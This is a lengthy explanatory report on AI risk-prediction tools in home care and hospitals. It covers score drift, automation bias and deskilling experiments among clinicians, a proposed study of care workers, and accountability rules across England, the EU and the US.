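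A home care version would also lack the hospital's quick response. A doctor can reach a hospital bedside in minutes, while a home care alert at six in the evening might not bring a phone call until the next morning.

### When a tool changes its own input

A model such as CONCERN is trained on records of how people behaved before it was introduced. If using the tool changes that behaviour, the new records will differ from the training data, and the scores will become less reliable even though the software has not changed. No study has yet measured how far this happens with CONCERN.

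Suppose nurses take six readings a shift from a patient who seems well and ten from one who worries them, and a risk score based on the number of readings turns yellow at eight. After a few years of using the score, they rely on it to warn them and take only seven readings from a worrying patient. The score stays green, although the patient is just as ill as those who used to get ten.

Drift can also push scores up. If the hospital requires hourly readings for every patient with a red score, the extra readings may keep the score red after the patient has recovered. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come might chart more often to raise the score. That could help her patient, but it would make red scores less informative on wards where nurses did this.

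Reducing paperwork could also cause drift. Rossetti and a colleague argue that AI should relieve nurses, who can make an entry every minute, of low-value data entry. But if a monitor files readings automatically every five minutes, their frequency no longer reflects a nurse's decision to go back and check, so the model would need some other sign of the nurse's worry.

Cera's tools could drift in similar ways. Its alerts add tasks to visits, so a worker whose visits are already too short may record "change in mood" less often after learning that it leads to more tasks. If a language model drafts the notes, sentiment analysis would partly score the language model's style instead of the worker's concern.

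A tool that helps staff prevent harm can also appear to become less accurate. In the base-rate example, 240 of 531 alerts were correct. If staff prevent a fifth of those 240 falls, the records show only 192 correct alerts, and the tool's apparent precision drops from 45 to 36 per cent. Retraining on these records would lead the model to underestimate risk unless the agency also recorded what staff did after each alert. Training on records where workers' calls had averted admissions would cause the same problem.

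The CONCERN trial shows that the system helped over a year, even with any drift in that time. It can't show what will happen when most nurses on a ward have never worked without the score. Hospitals could watch for this by still calculating scores in a few randomly chosen units but hiding them from staff. If nurses there began to chart worrying patients differently from nurses who could see the scores, the tool would be the likely cause. But patients in those units would go without a system that appears to save lives, so a hospital might prefer to compare new charts with records from before the system arrived.

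### A concern with a low score

The example tool that catches 80 per cent of falls gives no warning for 60 of the 300 clients who fall. At Cera's published recall of 61 per cent, 117 would get no warning. For clients the tool misses, the worker's own call to the office may be the only warning.

NHS England's account of the Concern Predictor describes what managers do after an alert. There is no equivalent step for a worrying note that triggers no alert, so it could go unread. Faculty's page describes nurses working down a list from the highest risk to the lowest, so clients near the bottom get attention only if the nurses have time. This may be a sensible way to use scarce nurses, who might have reached even fewer people at risk without the list. But a low-scoring client whose care worker is worried needs some other route to a nurse.

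When a worker calls to say that a client seems unsteady, a low risk score based on yesterday's notes gives the care coordinator no reason to doubt her, because the score doesn't take today's unsteadiness into account. CONCERN's score updates every hour as nurses chart, but a home care score may not change until the worker files her report, and then only if the report contains something the model has learned to treat as a sign of risk.

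Coordinators could take a green score to mean that the client is safe, when it means only that the model detected little risk in the care record. Workers who ring with concerns and are told "she's green" a few times may stop ringing. A grey label reading "no alert" would be less reassuring. An agency could also tell coordinators to speak to the worker before looking at the score, and never to close a call just because the score is low.

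The agency could log these calls to test whether they add anything. In the example, 60 of the 9,469 clients without an alert fall, or 0.6 per cent. Suppose workers call with concerns about 200 of those clients, and 20 of the 200 fall within the week. That is 10 per cent, so the workers are picking up risks that the model misses. If only one of the 200 fell, the calls would seem to add little, but help that arrived after a call might have prevented some falls. The agency would therefore also need to count the visits at which a nurse found something to treat.

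## Experiments on human judgment beside AI

A care coordinator who hears a worried worker on the phone and sees a low risk score on the screen has to decide which to rely on. Researchers have studied similar decisions by giving nurses and doctors AI advice that was sometimes wrong and recording how often they followed it. Others have measured how well doctors perform without an AI tool after months of using one.

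### Right and wrong predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor patients remotely. Each participant worked through ten cases on a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and much lower ratings to the rest. The researchers varied the AI help on the screen, showing none, a prediction of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes marking the relevant data, or both.

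Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100 per cent. The results appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* the same year.

Performance can fall by more than 100 per cent if it is measured as the gap between two ratings. Suppose, with made-up figures, that participants without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of four points. Accurate predictions would widen the gap to about six. A fall of more than 100 per cent would make the gap negative, meaning participants would be more concerned about the safe patients than about those in danger.

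The AI's notes did not stop wrong predictions from misleading participants, even when the marked data contradicted the prediction. A solid red bar showing the AI's estimate influenced them more than everything else on the screen. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 nurses were too few to show whether qualified staff are better at resisting bad advice.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a smaller test, in which 59 working nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short written cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

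They did this even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. They also rated the wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Some may have felt uneasy about a recommendation and accepted it anyway.

Choudhury and colleagues had no group working without AI, so some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) included such a comparison. Physicians saw the AI's suggestions in some simulated consultations, while in others the AI ran unseen in the background. Their first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they saw it and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden.

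Cases that mislead an AI system evidently mislead doctors too. Doctors' decisions matched the system's wrong suggestions 40 per cent of the time when the suggestions were hidden and 57 per cent when they were visible. An experiment without an unaided group will therefore overstate automation bias. Seeing the advice may have added about 16 points, but chance could also explain a difference of that size in so few consultations.

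### Wrong flags and missing flags

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes two experiments on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 images beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the other, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases, including some cancers that the AI had missed, with and without AI prompts.

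| Participants | What the AI did | Correct in the better condition | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Suggested a wrong rating | 79.7%, with correct suggestions | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Suggested a wrong rating | 81.3%, with correct suggestions | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Suggested a wrong rating | 82.3%, with correct suggestions | 45.5% |
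| Breast-screening readers | Failed to flag a cancer | 71% of cancers found, with no AI | 39% of cancers found |

The last row bears most directly on home care. After a false alert, someone usually checks on the client and finds them well, but a missed alert prompts no visit. If staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, as the screening readers seem to have done, they will miss some people they would have caught without the tool. The reader study was small, though, and its test included more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

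People can follow bad advice from colleagues as readily as from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A home care worker may likewise drop a justified concern about a client when her coordinator says "she's always like that."

AI advice can still improve care overall, because most of it may be right. A Swedish trial randomised 105,934 women to mammogram reading with or without AI support. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and did 44 per cent less reading. As a very rough calculation from Morey's figures, if accurate advice raises performance by 55 per cent and wrong advice lowers it by 100 per cent, the two effects cancel out when about 65 per cent of the advice is accurate.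 Above that level the average patient gains, but patients with wrong predictions are still worse off than without the tool.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. They scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92. Sánchez suggests a possible explanation, which nobody has tested: checking a full diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one, whereas checking a flagged spot on an image takes a glance. If so, a home care alert that reads "has drunk less than usual since Tuesday" would be easier to use well than one that reads "high risk".

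### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The same doctors then did some examinations with the AI and others without it.

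*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), an expert summary, describes a study that compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The true fall is probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

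This is a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. Nobody randomly assigned some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed at the centres could have caused the fall. Several changes are plausible rivals:

- Work increased. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas.
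- The centres reorganised. Another commentator, Allan Tucker, noted major changes to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study.
- Doctors may have withdrawn the camera faster. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report withdrawal times, which strongly affect detection.
- The patients differed. The share of women fell from 62 to 55 per cent, and the share of patients under sedation rose from 77 to 82 per cent. The change in sex cannot explain the fall, because men in the study were more likely to have adenomas found, so more men should have pushed detection up. Other differences that nobody recorded might have pushed it down.

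Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for a marker that never appeared. An eye-tracking study that Zhou cites found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such a tool. Such a habit could cause harm without any loss of skill, and it might disappear quickly.

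A Norwegian trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025 separates the two possibilities better. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

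| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that detection after the AI's removal was no better or worse than before in either group. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same.

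The studies used different AI systems and counted different growths, so they do not directly contradict each other. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their earlier level, and probably between 0.76 and 1.12. That range allows for a modest lasting loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations while the Norwegians had stopped.

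The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. Experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which may have masked a small loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

Budzyń's team pointed out that any test of AI assistance can overstate the benefit if people in the unaided group have become less watchful through earlier use of AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Part of that eight-point gap could come from such a decline, but Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without checking which doctors had used the tools before. Home care agencies that compare visits with and without a score could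 overstate its benefit in the same way if the same workers do both.

### Tests of remedies

Warning people that AI makes mistakes is a simple remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples from imaginary patients with the help of a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias participants adopted. The diseases, images and AI were all invented, so participants had no knowledge of their own to set against the advice. A care worker who has known a client for two years has such knowledge, and a warning might help her more or might make no difference.

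Longer training did not fully protect physicians from wrong AI advice in a trial that Sánchez describes. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI before they received advice from a language model. Half of them received advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

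Showing people the evidence behind an AI's advice gets them to look at it, but has not clearly made their judgments more accurate. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. The AI's recommendation was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card showing which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for there, but no diagnosis or confidence score.

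When the AI was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds against 4.3. They rejected 56.5 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2 per cent in the other group. That is only about nine more rejections in 168 chances, and Han and colleagues do not claim it as an improvement.

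The card appeared alongside the AI's recommendation, so the experiment did not test showing evidence without a recommendation. In Morey's study, participants who saw both the evidence and the red bar followed the bar, which suggests that the difference matters. A home care version might leave out the risk level and show the coordinator three notes about untouched meals.

Hospitals offer a good practical precedent for recording one's own judgment first. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses in four units rate how worried they were about each patient on a five-point scale, at the start of the shift and whenever their view changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Busy staff can therefore record their hunches as useful ratings, but the study does not show that rating first protects anyone from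 wrong advice.

The order should matter in principle, because a rating that a worker enters after seeing a red bar partly reflects the bar. If workers enter their ratings first, an agency can also count how often they change their minds after seeing a score, and check whether the changes are for the better.

Regular practice without the tool is still only a proposal. In a letter responding to the Polish study and sharing its title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended that staff have scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. They argued that staff who hand a task to a reliable tool can reasonably spend their attention elsewhere, provided they keep enough skill for when the tool fails or misleads.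 Budzyń and colleagues replied that their own study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the deskilling effect is real before anyone chooses a remedy.

### From the screen to the client's home

Morey's participants watched patients remotely on a screen, so their position was closer to that of a nurse or care coordinator in an agency's office than to that of a worker in the client's home. The coordinator sees the score but not the client, and has several other clients to deal with. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry that coordinators will dismiss a worker's call than that workers will stop observing clients themselves.

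Many home care workers never see a score, and those Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues interviewed did not know that AI was part of their jobs. Workers cannot defer to a score they do not see, but they may still call in less often if their calls change nothing or if they assume someone else is checking their notes. None of the experiments measured either effect, because participants worked alone and gave their own final answers.

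In a clinical experiment, a nurse who disagrees with the AI enters a different answer and the case ends. A home care worker who disagrees has to ring the office instead and persuade somebody who may be looking at a green label. She can fail to persuade them even if she resists automation bias perfectly, so measuring only her judgment would miss that failure.

The tasks also differ. Participants reading an X-ray are asked a set question with a definite answer, such as whether it shows fluid, but a home care worker has to notice for herself that a client might have an infection, often while she is lifting or cooking. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants' trust in right and wrong advice differed less on cases they considered difficult. That result was exploratory, but it suggests that open-ended judgments may be more vulnerable to bad advice than the experiments imply.

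Experience gave some protection in the mammogram study, where very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners when the suggestion was wrong. Choudhury's participants with more than ten years in practice were also better at telling good advice from bad. If knowing a particular client works like clinical experience, a regular worker should be harder to mislead than a stranger. High staff turnover would then make wrong scores more dangerous, but this is an inference from people reading images.

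The colonoscopy results transfer least well to home care because those doctors used a tool that helped them spot abnormalities during the procedure. A home care risk score arrives between visits and doesn't point out signs such as bruises, so any loss of skill is more likely to affect workers' decisions to report a problem than their ability to notice it.

Hospital units that used CONCERN had fewer deaths, which is encouraging evidence from real patients, but the trial measured the effect of the whole system and did not test whether staff would catch planted errors.

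### The missing experiment on home care workers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether home care workers still catch and report problems when an AI system advises them or their office. There appears to be no such experiment with social workers either, although a method for one exists. In *Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers' complex decision-making* (2025), researchers worked with registered social workers in England to write model answers to four invented cases. Researchers can score other social workers' free-text decisions against these answers and compare the scores before and after introducing a new tool.

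Written cases would suit coordinators, but they couldn't test whether care workers notice changes, because mentioning that the client left her tea points out the very sign the worker should spot. Workers would need staged visits with an actor playing a client they have met several times in earlier sessions, so that they have some idea of what is normal for her. In some later visits the client is slower, more confused or short of breath, and in others nothing has changed. The worker can ring a real coordinator, who also takes part in the study.

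Researchers would randomly assign pairs of workers and coordinators to one of four groups:

| Group | Worker sees | Coordinator sees | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No score | No score | How well people do unaided |
| 2 | No score | A risk score | Whether coordinators overrule justified calls |
| 3 | A risk score | A risk score | Whether workers also stop calling |
| 4 | A score, after rating their own concern | The worker's rating, then the score | Whether recording judgment first helps |

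Some scores would be wrong on purpose. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 physicians, also put deliberate errors into the AI's advice, on three of six cases. The home care experiment should include wrong scores about as often as a real tool produces them, because people who see an error every other time soon learn to distrust the system. Most of the wrong scores should be low scores for clients who are unwell.

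The main outcome would be whether somebody arranged help for the unwell client. Researchers would also record whether the worker noticed the change, whether she rang, what she said and what the coordinator did, to find where the human check failed. Visits in which nothing had changed would show how many needless calls each arrangement produces.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose unaided pairs get help for 70 per cent of unwell clients, and a misleading low score cuts this to 60 per cent. To detect that difference, each group would need about 350 staged visits in which the client is unwell and the score is low. If each worker made four such visits, the experiment would need about 90 workers per group, or 360 in all. The real number would be higher, because one worker's decisions resemble each other, but it might not be far above the 462 people who took part in Morey's experiment.

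Testing for skill loss would take longer. After six months or a year of ordinary work, researchers would repeat the staged visits, without a score, with workers from agencies that had used one and from similar agencies that had not. Randomly choosing which agencies got the tool first would avoid the weakness of the Polish study. The sample should include people hired after the tool arrived, because the experienced Polish and Norwegian doctors had all learned to look before any software could help them.

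## Rules, guidance and liability: who answers for an error

When the human check fails for a client, the rules on who is accountable come from care regulation, data protection, product liability and employment law. Legislators wrote few of these rules with AI in home care in mind.

### A note that nobody followed up

On Tuesday morning a home care worker types "not herself today" into a client's visit record and drives to her next visit. The software recalculates the client's risk score overnight, and it stays low. The branch manager rings clients from a list of high scores, so he does not ring this one. On Thursday an ambulance takes the client to hospital with a chest infection.

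| Party | What they would have to explain | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Why she wrote a note but did not ring | Her training and the company's instructions on when to ring |
| Manager | Why he did not see the note or call | The day's list, his workload and his authority to depart from the list |
| Care company | Why a worker's concern reached nobody unless the score rose | Its procedures, and how it tested the software before relying on it |
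| Software supplier | Whether the model processed the note, and how many ill clients it misses | Logs, test results and sales material |
| Public payer | Whether its contract paid for time to report and follow up | The contract and its payment rules |

Responsibility depends largely on whether the note counts as a report. If only a model processes the note, it reaches nobody with the power to act. VNS Health's aides must report every change to the supervisor at once, so an aide who only typed a note would have broken that rule. But if the company had told its staff that the software checks every note, the worker did what her employer asked.

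To win damages, the client would usually also have to show that a call on Tuesday would have changed the outcome. Antibiotics two days earlier might have kept her at home, or she might have needed hospital anyway. A regulator doesn't have to settle that question, because it can act against an unsafe arrangement before anyone comes to harm.

### England: the company answers first

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates home care companies in England. According to its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, CQC does not assess or approve particular technologies but applies its general rules to whatever a provider uses. Regulation 12, on safe care, requires the company to assess risks to each client and do what is reasonably practicable to reduce them. Regulation 17, on governance, requires it to monitor risks and keep complete records, and CQC expects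 this to include monitoring what an AI system produces.

Under these rules, "the score was low" is a weak defence, because the company had the worker's concern in its own records from Tuesday morning. The company would have a better defence if it had told workers to ring with any concern, somebody had been answering the phone, and this worker hadn't rung.

A breach of Regulation 12 that causes avoidable harm is a criminal offence, unless the provider took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A 2026 conference publication from Care England, which represents care providers, describes providers and managers as "personally accountable" under the regulations. This accountability applies to the manager registered with CQC, but the person working through the list of scores may be a deputy who answers only to the employer.

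The worker is unlikely to be sued or prosecuted. English employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the client would normally sue the company. Care workers can be prosecuted for wilful neglect, but that hardly describes writing an honest note and not phoning. Her main risk is becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over, and losing her job.

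A council that pays for home care visits can't pass all responsibility to the company providing them. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints, treats the company's faults as the council's own. The ombudsman could ask whether the contract left the worker any paid time to ring the office.

The software supplier is furthest from the client. CQC regulates care providers, so the supplier answers mainly to the provider that buys its tool, under a contract that may cap what it owes. If it sells the tool for a medical purpose, such as predicting illness, it may also have to meet the rules for medical devices. English product liability law dates from 1987 and doubtfully covers software that a company uses over the internet.

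The government issued two sets of AI guidance for social care in autumn 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published in September for care providers, requires a member of care staff to review any care plan that AI helps to write. That rule would not have helped on Tuesday, because the software produced no document to review.

The second set, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), was published jointly with the health department on 20 November. It is non-statutory, so nobody can prosecute or sue a company simply for ignoring it, but a regulator or court could still use it to judge what a careful company would have done. It is aimed mainly at councils, though its principles extend to other care providers. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork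 and free more time for care* (2026), those principles cover governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight.

In the same announcement, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing AI. Councils and suppliers have put more emphasis on the individual professional's responsibility. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions the Social Care Institute for Excellence held that summer with four suppliers, two sector bodies and 54 participants, mostly from councils. They insisted that professionals must remain accountable and should review, challenge, amend and sign off what AI produces.

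Keeping accountability with "the professional" makes sense for a social worker who signs an assessment. It suits home care badly, because the care worker never signs off the score and may not know that it exists. If the same rule applies there, the company needs to name the professional who is accountable. CQC lists unclear accountability and liability among the risks of AI, yet it expects providers to have clear mechanisms for dealing with harm. For now, each company has to write its own rule on who answers for an error.

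### The European Union: the same note under different rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and one visit note could feed two systems that the Act treats differently. The high-risk list includes software that monitors or evaluates workers, or that allocates tasks according to their behaviour or traits. A system that marked care workers down for vague notes would therefore be high-risk.

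The client's risk score is harder to classify. The high-risk list includes tools that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential services, and tools that rank emergency patients. A score that prompts a phone call is probably neither, but it could still count as high-risk if the supplier intends it to predict illness and the law on medical devices requires an outside body to check it.

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The company using it must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the task, and give them the support they need. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

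None of this yet protects the client or the worker. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Even then, the oversight duties may not catch an error like Tuesday's. The manager might have full authority to reverse a score, but if his screen lists only the high scores, he has no reason to look at this client.

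Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The conditions are stricter for health data, where the main exceptions are explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

The company would reply that its software decided nothing, because a manager chooses whom to ring. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar defence and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A manager who rings every client with a high score and nobody else is drawing strongly on the score. It is still unclear whether failing to ring someone is a decision, and whether the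 effect is significant enough when nobody refused her anything. Britain's version of the rule, which Parliament rewrote in 2025, depends on whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will change suppliers' liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was negligent. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

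Software can miss an illness without being defective. Cera's published model for predicting falls caught 61 per cent of them, so a client who fell without a warning could not show from that alone that the software was defective. The claim would be stronger if the supplier had advertised a much higher figure, or if the software had failed to load a day's notes without alerting anyone.

### The United States: a rule for collecting data, few for reusing it

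The law on electronic visit verification (EVV) requires states to keep the burden on agencies low and to follow federal health privacy law. It does not address whether a state, agency or vendor may use the visit data to schedule workers, discipline them or train a model.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, fills part of the gap for clients. An agency it covers may use clients' records to improve its own services without asking the clients. A vendor that processes the records needs permission in its contract with the agency to use them, but once someone has removed the details that identify clients, the law no longer restricts the data. HIPAA does not protect employment records, so a worker's arrival times and locations depend mostly on state law and on whatever a union has negotiated.

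The client's claim would rest on state negligence law, but both the agency and the aide could cite the federal rule that aides must report changes. The agency could argue that the aide never reported the change, and the aide could argue that the agency had set up its software so that no nurse saw her notes. The federal rule covers certified home health agencies, but many personal care agencies work only under state rules. In programmes where clients hire their own workers, the client who fell ill was the supervisor, and there may be no other manager.

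States have begun to regulate AI at work and in health care, each covering a different part of the case:

- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, discipline, dismissal or conditions of work. They may not use it in ways that discriminate. This would matter if the agency used software to decide whether to discipline the worker.
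- California's privacy regulator has written rules, with compliance due from January 2027, for larger businesses that let software make significant decisions, including how to allocate work. Workers will get notice, access to information about the decision and, in some cases, a right to opt out.
- Texas has required health care providers since January 2026 to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Its definition covers services by licensed, registered or certified people, which probably leaves out many home care attendants.

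None of these laws establishes who is liable when a score misses an illness. American home care workers have better remedies over wages, as the PPL settlement in New York illustrates, than over how agencies use their observations.

### What a real review needs

Lacey's contributors supported having a "human in the loop", a person who checks what software does, but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy office. If the company had told its manager to review scores before acting on them, whether he caught Tuesday's note would still have depended on conditions that the company controls.

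The manager must be able to ring a client with a low score, or send her a nurse, without anyone else's approval. California's rules count a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the power to change the decision.

If the manager sees only a score, he can't assess the reasons for it. If the screen showed the note "not herself today" beside the low score, with the worker's name and how often she had visited, he could see that a regular worker was worried. He would also need to know whether the score already included that morning's note.

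In a hypothetical branch with 200 visits a day, reading every note for 30 seconds would take a manager 100 minutes. The app could instead ask each worker whether the client had changed since the last visit. If one in 20 said yes, the manager could use the same 100 minutes to spend ten minutes on each of those ten notes, which is enough to ring the worker and the client. CQC acknowledges that overseeing AI can increase workload, so if a company adds a review without adding hours, the reviewer will mostly just sign off.

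The social workers who feared for their jobs if they contradicted a child protection score had formal authority to do so. An EU directive on platform work requires platforms to give the people who oversee their automated systems authority to override decisions, and to protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. It would cover some apps that send care workers to clients, but not an ordinary home care company.

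The worker also needs protection, so nobody should count the call against her if the manager rings her and the client turns out to be well. A company can check whether disagreement is safe by counting how often managers act on low scores. If they never do in six months, either the software is very good or nobody is reviewing it.

The two also need different explanations. The manager needs to know what a low score is based on and what share of ill clients it misses. The worker needs to know who will see her note, how soon, and when she should ring instead. On Tuesday, the on-screen message "nobody reads this until tomorrow" might have made her pick up the phone, whereas a chart of the factors behind the score would not have helped her.

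CQC expects companies to recognise, report and investigate errors so that staff can learn from them. EQ Care, a provider featured in Care England's publication, describes monthly blame-free "Lessons Learned Labs" open to all staff. A session on this case would be more useful if the supplier attended, since the supplier may be the only one able to explain why the score did not change.

### Told or asked

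The note may later be used to train the next version of the model. In Britain and the EU, the company must tell the worker what it does with data about her, and tell her before using the data for a new purpose, but it generally doesn't need her consent. European data protection regulators consider consent a poor basis for employers to use, because a worker who needs the job can't freely refuse. German law gives workers a collective say, since a works council, where there is one, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

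Most of what the note reveals is about the client, and her health data have stronger protection. A company can fairly easily justify using these data to run her care, but it is harder to justify passing them to a supplier that wants to build a product for other companies. The company could ask for her consent, but Lacey's contributors doubted that consent means much when people depend on a service or do not know what the AI does.

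Karolina Gerlich, who runs the British Care Workers' Charity, argues in *Whose Data Is It Anyway* that companies often reuse care data without clear explanation or consent, and that this reduces care workers to data collectors. She gives no figures for how often this happens. She wants a firm limit so that nobody extracts or shares care data in ways that conflict with the purpose for which people gave it. She also asks who is responsible when an algorithm shapes a decision and harm follows, and warns that liability may shift to workers who have lost their say.

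Her charity and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI brought care workers together in May 2024 to write a statement of what they expect from employers, developers, councils and regulators. This work was part of a wider Oxford project that involved more than 70 people and organisations and aimed to fill gaps in official guidance, according to the institute's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025). Thorn and Casson, who helped to run the project, also set up a working group of technology suppliers, which produced a pledge on responsible use. A pledge does not give the client in hospital anyone to sue, so the project's summit called on governments to work with regulators on "accountability structures", as the institute's *AI in Social Care Summit* records.

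Unions want enforceable rights, and in April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, published a draft bill that would make employers consult workers before introducing high-risk AI. It would also let workers demand a personal explanation of AI decisions about them and a human review. Parliament has not passed the bill.

A worker could reasonably want credit as well as privacy. Peterborough council built an AI assistant, Hey Geraldine, on the knowledge of one experienced occupational therapist. The health department reports that the assistant has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or some 300 hours in all. Colleagues know that its answers draw on an expert's knowledge, but home care workers' notes are pooled, so nobody can tell whose skill at spotting a client's decline the model has learned from.

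### Records that workers keep themselves

If the worker had rung on Tuesday and nobody had answered, her own record might show the call even if the company's did not. In *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, researchers at Cornell University and their partners adapted WeClock, an open-source phone app, so that home care workers in New York State could log their hours, locations and unpaid extra work. Eleven workers and 15 advocates took part. The workers came mainly through Healthcare Workers Rising, a non-profit linked to the country's largest health care union.

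The workers made 138 journal entries. They recorded paying for a bus or taxi 36 times and arriving early or leaving late 19 times. Five entries mentioned extra health-related tasks, five difficulty reaching the agency, and three a mistake in the care plan. These numbers are far too small to show how often agencies fail to answer. But a worker whose client went to hospital would want evidence such as a dated entry reading "rang the office twice, no reply".

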